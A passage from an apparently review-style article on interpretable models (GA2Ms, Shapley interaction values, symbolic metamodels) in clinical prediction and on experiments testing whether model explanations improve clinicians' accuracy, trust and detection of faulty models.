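| Kidney impairment | +1.2 |
| The drug | +0.45 |
| Not smoking | −0.25 |
| Kidney impairment and the drug together | +0.8 |
| Total | 0, a risk of 50% |

The doctor reads this column, and the researcher looks at the joint term for all four combinations of kidney status and drug use. Both answers come from the model itself, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

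### What the pneumonia model revealed

The pneumonia case that Lipton retells began in the mid-1990s with a project to predict which patients could safely stay out of hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate rule-learning system produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers concluded that the networks must have learned it too. They chose logistic regression because, although they knew how to correct a network for asthma, they could not know how many similar errors it contained.

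Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 14,199 patients from that project, 10.86% of whom had died. The model used 46 features and kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. It again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the same thing about chest pain, but nobody knew because the rule-learning system had produced no rule about it.

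The asthma error was a main effect, so a search for interactions would not have found it. An attribution method could have, if someone had looked at the scores of a patient with asthma. The model's term for age and cancer is an interaction, because risk rose with age among patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers, which is plausible but untested.

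The curves also exposed problems in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because whoever compiled the data had entered normal or unmeasured rates as zero. The curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact of the model.

An expert can correct a GA2M by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. Deleting the asthma term would give patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients. That risk is probably still too low for a patient with asthma who is sent home without intensive care, and a related feature such as chronic lung disease may contribute to the error. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected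 model good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under usual care, but not for deciding on treatment.

### How accurate was it?

Caruana and colleagues used the second dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. They trained the models on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
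|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M matched or beat the black boxes in the table. Most of its advantage over logistic regression came from the single-feature curves, since adding pairwise interactions raised the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.004. The comparison omits the neural network from the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That margin would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

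These results show that a readable model could compete on two hospital datasets in 2015. They don't show how a GA2M would compare with current black boxes, and other evidence about clinical data is indirect. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, found that GAMs without interactions did fairly well against boosted trees and random forests on four small, non-clinical datasets, though a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex ones.

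### A readable model can still be long

The readmission model has 4,456 terms. For one patient, it predicted a 93.3% chance of readmission, and these six terms raised the risk most:

| Feature | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 40 hospital stays in total | 0.314 |
| 19 stays in the last 12 months | 0.302 |
| 10 stays in the last 6 months | 0.278 |
| 4 stays in the last 3 months | 0.214 |
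| Amount of amoxicillin, an antibiotic | 0.199 |
| Amount of verapamil, a heart drug | 0.187 |

The six largest terms together add 1.49, less than a third of the about 4.95 needed to move from the baseline risk of 8.9% to 93.3%. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. That is still far more than a doctor can weigh in a consultation. Four of the six largest terms also count overlapping hospital stays, so their separate sizes mean little.

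Pair terms make a model more work to read. In the pneumonia model, the effect of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, depends on its own curve and on at least three heat maps, which pair it with breathing rate, glucose and sodium. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, point out that heat maps are harder to read than curves and that a reader may have to study several overlapping terms at once.

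They also show what a GA2M misses when three or more features interact. On noise-free data from nine physics equations, R² (the share of the variation that a model reproduces) ranged from 0.835 to 0.981 for GA2Ms and from 0.981 to 0.999 for XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. The gap may be smaller in medicine, where noise hides many complex interactions. In the hospital data, the tiny gain from adding pairs suggests that triples would have added little.

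### From Shapley values to additive terms

The contributions in the bleeding table are the same numbers that Shapley interaction values would give for this patient and population. Bordt and von Luxburg prove a general version of this. They define n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. With n = 1 these are ordinary Shapley values, and with n = 2 they are Shapley interaction values. If n equals the number of features, the score of a group S is

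f_S = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

where v(L) is, as before, the model's expected output when only the features in L are known. For a pair, this is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). In the bleeding example, the expected log-odds is −2.2 when nothing is known, −1 for a patient with kidney impairment, −1.75 for one who takes the drug and 0.25 for one with both. The joint term is therefore 0.25 + 1 + 1.75 − 2.2 = 0.8.

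Bordt and von Luxburg proved that n-Shapley values recover a model's terms exactly if no term combines more than n features. The result holds for interventional values, and for observational values if the features are independent. The recovered terms are centred on the comparison population, so they may look different from the formula the modeller wrote down. As a check, Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM without interactions and ran Kernel SHAP on it. The scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

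If n is too low, the scores mix the terms, as ordinary Shapley values do when they split joint effects among features. Positive and negative effects can then cancel, so a feature with several interactions can score zero.

For a GA2M, the local scores and the global model contain the same information, but explaining a complex black box may require scores for much larger groups of features. A random forest that predicted people's incomes relied heavily on high-order interactions, and scoring every possible group is impractical for 31 features. Sampling error is another obstacle. In tests on an artificial checkerboard pattern, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but doing the same for a seven-way interaction would have required a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed false lower-order effects.

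A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain in other ways. A nearest-neighbour model had a very high degree of interaction in these tests, but you can explain its prediction by pointing to the similar past cases it used. However, it tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

### Fitting a formula to a black box

A hospital may already have an accurate black box that it doesn't want to replace. Alaa and van der Schaar proposed fitting a symbolic metamodel, a formula g that imitates the black box f as closely as possible. They measure the difference by

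ℓ(g, f) = ∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx

over all possible inputs, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In practice, they draw random inputs and compare the two outputs. This needs no patient records, but it gives the same weight to combinations of measurements that never occur as to common ones.

They then need a way to search through formulas. A theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1957 guarantees that any continuous function of d features can be built from addition and functions of one variable:

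g(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ^out( Σⱼ gᵢⱼ^in(xⱼ) )

The full version needs 2d + 1 outer functions. Alaa and van der Schaar simplify it by dropping the outer functions and adding products of features to allow interactions:

g(x) = Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ)

This is a GA2M in which each pair term depends only on the product of its two features. The two ways of building a readable model therefore produce nearly the same kind of formula.

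Each one-variable function is a Meijer G-function, a very general function that Cornelis Meijer introduced in 1936. It is defined by an integral in the complex plane:

G(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ [ Π Γ(bⱼ − s) Π Γ(1 − aⱼ + s) ] / [ Π Γ(1 − bⱼ + s) Π Γ(aⱼ − s) ] xˢ ds

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The a's and b's are adjustable parameters, and four whole numbers set how many of them go into each product. Different settings turn G into a polynomial, an exponential, a logarithm, a sine or one of many less familiar functions. In one simple case, with a single parameter b, G(x) is xᵇe⁻ˣ. Changing b smoothly from 0 to 2 turns e⁻ˣ into x²e⁻ˣ.

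That smoothness lets gradient descent find the formula by changing the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Earlier methods of symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data, usually combined functions from a fixed list by trial and selection. If gradient descent produces a function outside the class the user accepts, the algorithm searches nearby parameters for an acceptable one and substitutes a polynomial if it finds none.

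### Reading importance and interactions from the formula

Once there is a formula, calculus provides both kinds of explanation. Alaa and van der Schaar use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one patient by its slopes and curvature. The slope for a feature measures its importance. The mixed derivative for two features, which is how fast the slope for one changes as the other varies, measures their interaction.

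They illustrate the idea with an invented formula for heart disease risk:

g = x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁))

where x₁ is age and x₂ is blood pressure, both rescaled. For a patient with 0.5 on each, the slopes are 0.42 for age and 0.20 for blood pressure, and the mixed derivative is 0.70. A small increase in age would therefore raise this patient's predicted risk about twice as much as an equal increase in blood pressure, and age matters more at higher blood pressures.

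A slope doesn't always answer the doctor's question, though. In the GA2M for pneumonia, the curve for age is nearly flat in the oldest patients, at about 0.35 above average. The slope for a 95-year-old would be close to zero, even though old age is an important reason for that patient's high risk. With an additive formula, the value of each term is a better guide than its slope.

### Results on artificial functions and on patients

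Alaa and van der Schaar first tested the method on functions of one variable. For e^(−3x), it found e^(−2.99x), while symbolic regression returned a quadratic. The method also recovered x/(x + 1)². For a Bessel function, it reached an R² of 0.999, against 0.116 for symbolic regression. On three of the artificial datasets used to test L2X, the slopes ranked the relevant features about as well as L2X did.

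The clinical test used records of 2,000 breast cancer patients from the UK cancer registry. An XGBoost model predicted death within five years from age, tumour size, tumour grade, the number of affected lymph nodes and oestrogen-receptor status. Its AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, the risk equation most used in practice. Alaa and van der Schaar fitted formulas to both models and concluded that PREDICT gave too much weight to some features and too little to others. They also report that the formula helped them understand interactions between receptor status, lymph nodes and tumour size. But they give an AUROC only for XGBoost, not for the formula that a clinician would use instead.

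A later application suggests that the loss can be substantial. In *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models*, Jana, Minacapelli and colleagues (2021) predicted severe outcomes in 392 Covid-19 patients from 20 features, then fitted a formula to each of three black-box models.

| Black box | AUROC of the black box | AUROC of its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.790 |
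| LightGBM, a form of boosted trees | 0.833 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost | 0.820 | 0.752 |

All three formulas did worse than their models, though the exact differences are uncertain because the test set had only 118 patients. The formulas also gave high importance to bilirubin and D-dimer, two blood tests that none of the black boxes had among its top five features. This looks more like an error if the formulas are meant to explain the black boxes, but Jana and colleagues treat it as a discovery because other research links both tests to severe Covid-19. Their ranking also used only the single-feature terms. In the formula for the random forest, the largest single-feature coefficient was 0.009, while the largest pair coefficient was 3.81.

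### Are these formulas readable?

The conference reviewers of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper liked the idea, but one did not see how combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners, and still had some doubt after the reply. The review summary also lists the case for calling the models interpretable among the paper's main shortcomings. Alaa and van der Schaar answer that users can restrict the formula to simpler functions, such as algebraic ones for medicine. That restriction may reduce accuracy. In their own test on the Bessel function, the polynomial version had an R² of −4.75, far worse than predicting the average every time.

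The formula's length is another problem. Ten features produce 55 terms, and the 20 features in the Covid-19 study produce 210, yet the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends metamodels especially when a reader wants a concise formula.

Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, shortened the formulas with Symbolic Pursuit. Each term is a G-function of a weighted sum of all the features:

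g(x) = Σₖ wₖ gₖ(vₖ · x)

The algorithm fits one term, then fits the next to whatever error remains, and stops when the formula is close enough. In 48 of 50 tests on five non-clinical datasets, the formula had at most three terms. The average R² between formula and black box was at least 0.95 for nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and 0.90 for the other.

Interactions can be hard to see even in a short formula. For the bleeding model, Symbolic Pursuit could use a single curve of K + D, which would add 0, 0.5 or 3 to the log-odds for patients with neither risk factor, one or both. A reader would have to notice that the curve gets steeper to realize that the drug and kidney impairment interact. Crabbe and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the functions remain unfamiliar, and that the method may not suit tree-based models, whose predictions change in jumps. Many clinical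 risk models are tree-based.

Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, replaced G-functions with five familiar types: cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms and simple fractions. Their algorithm keeps a population of formulas. It tunes each one by gradient descent, discards the worst and creates new ones by swapping parts or changing functions at random. Explaining one neural network took 45 minutes, compared with 215 for Symbolic Pursuit. They compared R² on four functions of two variables:

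| Function | Original metamodel | Symbolic Pursuit | Primitive functions | Symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₀ + x₁) | 0.273 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.658 |
| sin(x₀x₁) | −2.039 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.988 |
| x₀x₁/(x₀² + x₁) | −5.461 | 0.878 | 0.895 | 0.256 |
| sinc(x₀² + x₁), a fading wave | −0.263 | 0.937 | 0.952 | 0.886 |

The original metamodel failed on sin(x₀x₁) even though its formula includes functions of the product x₀x₁ and could represent this one exactly, so the problem must have been in the fitting.

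Abroshan and colleagues correctly object that the original method, in the version people use, cannot represent a product of three features. Symbolic Pursuit can represent x₁x₂, contrary to their claim, because the product equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which needs only curves of weighted sums. They reasonably point out that a reader would struggle to see the interaction.

Familiar functions don't guarantee a readable result either. For exp(−3x₀ + x₁), their method returned

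0.854 exp( −2.438 sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁/(0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426) )

The exponential is right, but few readers would guess that the rest stands for −3x₀ + x₁.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar avoid naming the functions at all. Their Shape Arithmetic Expressions (SHAREs) combine plotted curves, like those of a GAM, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To keep a formula transparent, they let an operation join two parts only if the parts have no features in common. A reader can then understand each part separately before combining them. The bleeding model fits this rule:

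log-odds = 2(K + 0.25) × (D + 0.25) + (S − 3.125)

Each bracket is a curve of one feature, and the multiplication sign shows which two features interact. Such formulas can also include interactions among three or more features, but each feature can appear only once. In a collection of 100 physics equations, 86 fit this rule. However, if a drug strengthened the effects of age and of kidney function by different factors, no formula of this kind could represent the model exactly.

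### Should there be a black box at all?

A conference reviewer asked why anyone should fit a formula to a black box instead of to the original data. Abroshan and colleagues give two reasons: the user may want to understand that particular black box, or privacy rules may prevent access to the data. Neither reason applies to a hospital developing a new model from its own records. In the paper's test on yacht data, the formula predicted new cases slightly better than the neural network it was fitted to.

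Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on transparent models. A post hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, because then the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could imitate the model well but misdescribe how it works. The Covid-19 formulas may be similarly misleading about bilirubin and D-dimer.

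Rudin also argues on practical grounds that if a black box omits something important about a case, the person using it may not realize this, or may not know how far to adjust the risk. With a transparent model, the user can see what is included. Long input lists also cause mistakes. With 130 entries and a 1% error rate for each, most forms would contain at least one error.

This case is weaker if the transparent model is less accurate, because a less accurate model could also harm patients. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results led to better data and larger gains. The two hospital datasets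 fit this view but cannot establish it for medicine in general.

Defenders of post hoc methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. It argues that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model and can better judge how much weight to give it.

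They also distinguish explaining a prediction from justifying a decision. Knowing which features produced a predicted risk of 30% doesn't show that 30% is right, whether the model is a GA2M or a black box. Evidence about the model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses can help justify using it, even if nobody can read its formula.

Hatherley and colleagues make a good case for explaining a black box that is already in use, but they give little reason to prefer a black box when a transparent model predicts equally well. Rudin accepts that black boxes can provide a baseline for performance. A hospital could train a GA2M and a black box on the same records and compare their predictions for patients not in those records. That test is harder for a commercial product, because a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a formula that anyone could use for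 free.

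## Do these explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Rudin and the defenders of post hoc explanations disagree partly about what doctors do with an explanation. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians the same cases with and without explanations. In the experiments that separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction, the explanation's added benefit has been small or uncertain. Explanations often raise clinicians' trust or confidence, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians notice when a model is wrong.

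### Trust, agreement, accuracy and detecting faults

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They measure reliance by how far a clinician's estimate moves towards the model's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

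If a doctor puts a patient's bleeding risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 50%, and changes their own to 41%, the weight of advice is 0.7 whether the patient's true risk is 50% or 5%. The accuracy of clinicians' estimates must therefore be measured separately. So must their ability to detect a faulty model, because an explanation could raise agreement by making clinicians accept more predictions, good and bad alike.

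Trust is the easiest of these outcomes to measure. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that used SHAP values to explain how a model classified heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Like the radiologists' ranking of REAL-X's selections, these answers are judgements about explanations and don't show whether anyone's diagnoses improved.

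Explanations often but not always increase trust. In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of 33 assessments of trust or confidence found an increase. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarizes another review, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it.

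The presentation of an explanation can also affect how much people trust it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding Occlusion-1 better and trusting it more, but much of the difference seemed to come from a preference for text over charts. A hospital that asks staff which of two explanation methods they trust more might therefore learn only which format they prefer.

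### What does an explanation add to a prediction?

Lundberg and colleagues introduced Prescience, an early clinical system with built-in explanations, in 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, it used operating-room sensors to predict low blood oxygen during anaesthesia and showed the risk factors behind each prediction. SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method for anaesthesia models, but Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found no standard way to evaluate explanations and a lack of prospective trials. In intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, similarly found that 64 studies used explanation methods but few linked the explanations to anything clinicians did.

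When researchers do test clinicians, they often show them the prediction and the explanation together. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians to predict how patients with advanced lung cancer would do on immunotherapy. Across 200 assessments, accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after the physicians saw the model's prediction with SHAP values. Nobody saw the prediction alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain, if any, came from the SHAP values.

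The same problem affects counts of successful studies. The imaging review reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. One of its examples is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, but the AI assistance included an explanation, so the rise doesn't show how much the explanation itself contributed.

A fairer test has three conditions: no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation.

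| Task | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fetus's age from ultrasound, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Choosing an insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Diagnosing the cause of acute respiratory failure, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

The ultrasound figures come from Nicolson and colleagues, who tested nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician on 65 images. Their explanations compared parts of each scan with similar parts of scans used to train the model. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested eight clinicians on 40 cases. The respiratory failure figures come from a randomized experiment with 457 clinicians, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could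 be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Clinicians did best with an explanation in all three experiments, but the evidence that it improved on AI without one is weak. For ultrasound and insulin, adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference to the error. For respiratory failure, the gains over no AI were 2.9 points without an explanation and 4.4 points with one, and their margins of error overlap widely. The ultrasound and insulin studies were small enough to miss a modest benefit, but their participants all did the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

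By contrast, MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that physicians diagnosing skin conditions did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The study tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. The lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

Confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. In the insulin study, clinicians rated their confidence at 7.18 out of ten without AI, 7.79 with the recommended dose, and 8.49 with both the dose and the explanation. In the ultrasound study, explanations slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates but had no significant effect on their trust in the model. By the end, participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice than at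 the start.

Averages also hide large differences between people. When Nicolson and colleagues added explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would have to test its own staff to find out.

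Experience did seem to matter in some other studies. In the insulin study, clinicians with one to three years of experience became significantly more accurate with the full system, but more senior clinicians hardly changed. Nicolson and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where explanations helped non-experts in the task but not experts. Less experienced clinicians may therefore benefit most from good explanations, though they may also be the most harmed by bad ones.

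### When the model or its explanation is wrong

The respiratory failure experiment included a deliberately biased model, which made the predictions for three of the six cases that each clinician saw with AI. Compared with no AI, the biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations thus recovered about two points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

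Those explanations made the fault visible. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The clinicians had the information they needed to reject the prediction, but most of the harm remained. However, the explanations marked areas of a chest X-ray. A written list of named features might make an irrelevant one easier to spot, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

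He and colleagues tested the opposite fault, a bad explanation of a reasonable recommendation. For ten cases, they shuffled the features and their contributions without the clinicians' knowledge, and experts checked that the resulting explanations made no clinical sense. The explanations' benefit, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians used the explanations but did not reliably recognize false ones.

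Citations may have a similar effect in systems based on language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with 70.8% accuracy without a language model and 82.6% with one. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

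Answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not have caused the whole change. If they did, they would raise acceptance of right answers by 43 points and lower rejection of wrong ones by 57 points. Citations would therefore improve decisions only if the model was right in more than 57% of these disagreements.

Explanations can sometimes help clinicians both accept correct AI recommendations and reject incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a clinician study that varied whether the recommendations were correct and found that explanations improved these decisions overall. But only 11 of the 57 studies in the review reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and three of those 11 also found some over-reliance or bias.

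### Why accepting more advice is not the same as giving better care

Whether clinicians should accept more of a model's advice depends on how good the advice is. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days, while the clinicians' was 14.3 days even with explanations. As a group, the clinicians would have done better by copying the model every time, so an explanation that increased agreement would have helped them.

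*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. The paper's model recommends fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. On the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

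Then 228 critical care physicians each received up to six complex cases for which five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. The experiment compared three ways of presenting the model's advice and didn't test explanations, but it shows why acceptance is a poor measure of quality.

| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
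|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation chose optimal treatments 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, that share would have fallen to 31.8%, so acceptance would have been a poor measure of success here. Seeing the recommendation did make them more likely to choose that exact treatment (26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI), and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

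Their tendency to adjust poor advice protected them. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. A count of acceptances would record each adjustment as a rejection, though the advice may have helped the physician find the better treatment. Some physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Still, none of the three formats led to significantly better decisions than no AI, so the 56.3% is promising but doesn't prove a benefit.

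Better choices on written cases also don't prove that patients receive better care. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomized trial that did measure patient outcomes. With an early warning system, patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure during surgery, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. That trial tested the whole warning system. To measure how explanations alone affect patients, researchers would have to give every doctor the warnings and randomize only the explanations.

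### The dispute over false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but that doctors cannot use them to decide whether to believe a single prediction. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarize this reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* before replying to it. A user often can't judge whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and has to rely on intuition. For instance, if a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor assumes that the model recognized a kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same part of the image.

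Explanations can therefore reassure a doctor about a prediction that nobody has shown to be right. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, which means testing the model's predictions on new patients, including patients from other hospitals. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still thinks explanations should be used to audit and monitor models and catch their flaws and biases.

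Interviews with heart clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* show how the reassurance can arise. Many supported SHAP because its explanations matched their clinical experience. One said they would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A match with experience is some evidence that the model uses sensible features, but it is little evidence about whether the predicted risk is right for this patient.

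Two models can also produce the same plausible list but make different predictions that matter for treatment. The two bleeding models gave one patient identical scores but predicted very different risks without the drug. A doctor would probably find the list convincing whichever model produced it.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the heat map problem mostly concerns images, not named features. A doctor who sees body mass index and glucose at the top of a list can consider whether the prediction is sensible and compare the list with other evidence. If the model has treated a laboratory result as harmless but the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a reason to distrust the prediction.

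This reply removes one source of confusion, since the doctor knows which measurement the list refers to. But the list may still be wrong about the model, or a doctor may accept it because it confirms an existing belief. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge such biases and recommend training, noting that people haven't abandoned significance tests even though researchers often misuse p-values. The comparison is fair, but they offer no experiment in which training helped clinicians catch a faulty model.

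Another argument against explanations is that medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, as long as trials show they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine treats other tools differently. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways its user needs to control. They also argue that a hospital should always validate a model and can decide separately whether the model needs explaining. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

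That last point is their strongest, and the pneumonia model supports it. Validating that model on new patients under usual care would not have exposed the asthma error. A trial might have done so, but only by putting patients at risk.

This is an argument for explaining models to the people who build and check them, which Ghassemi also supports. The two sides still disagree about explaining single predictions at the bedside. The experiment with the biased model favours Ghassemi's side for images, while Cinà and colleagues have a reasonable argument for named features but little direct evidence.

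### Has anyone shown clinicians the interactions?

Very few experiments have shown clinicians a model's interactions. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors could read a GA2M. They trained one to predict death in hospital from 34 features of intensive-care patients, then showed 12 doctors four of its single-feature curves and four of its heat maps for pairs of features. For each plot, the doctors read off values, judged whether statements about its shape were true, and decided whether the model should keep it.

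After watching only a ten-minute video, the doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. They did about as well on the heat maps as on the curves. They most often complained that the heat maps showed weak signals without sharp borders, and that some risks fluctuated with small changes in a measurement.

Deciding which terms to keep was much harder. The researchers had chosen four terms that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors' agreement on which to keep was 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that some doctors kept doubtful terms and planned to treat the output with caution, while others kept only terms that matched their knowledge. If so, two hospitals that each asked one doctor to correct the same model could end up with quite different models.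 The study did not measure whether reading the model led to better decisions about patients.

The insulin study by He and colleagues did measure decisions. It used the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which is related to Shapley interaction values and also scores single features and pairs. Clinicians could open a list of the ten most important items for each recommended dose. The list could include pairs, such as a past insulin dose and the blood glucose that followed. But no group saw a list with only single features, so the results in the table can't show whether the pairs helped.

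He and colleagues had also adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this pair a negative effect on the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added a constraint, the new explanation gave the pair a positive effect.

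Such constraints make explanations more believable but may also make them less true to the model. If the model had lowered the dose for that reason, the original explanation would have revealed a dangerous error that the corrected one would hide. Experts rated 74.3% of the items in the final explanations as fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they judged the items against medical guidance, not the model's behaviour.

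These two studies can't show whether clinicians decide better with a list of important features or with an account of how those features interact. A direct comparison would give clinicians the same predictions for the same patients and randomly assign each clinician to see either single-feature scores or scores that include interactions. Some cases should require a decision that depends on an interaction, such as whether to stop a drug in a patient with kidney impairment, and some should contain a false interaction that a careful reader could catch. Researchers could then measure whether the clinicians chose the right treatment and noticed the false interactions.

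## Which kind of explanation does each clinical task need?

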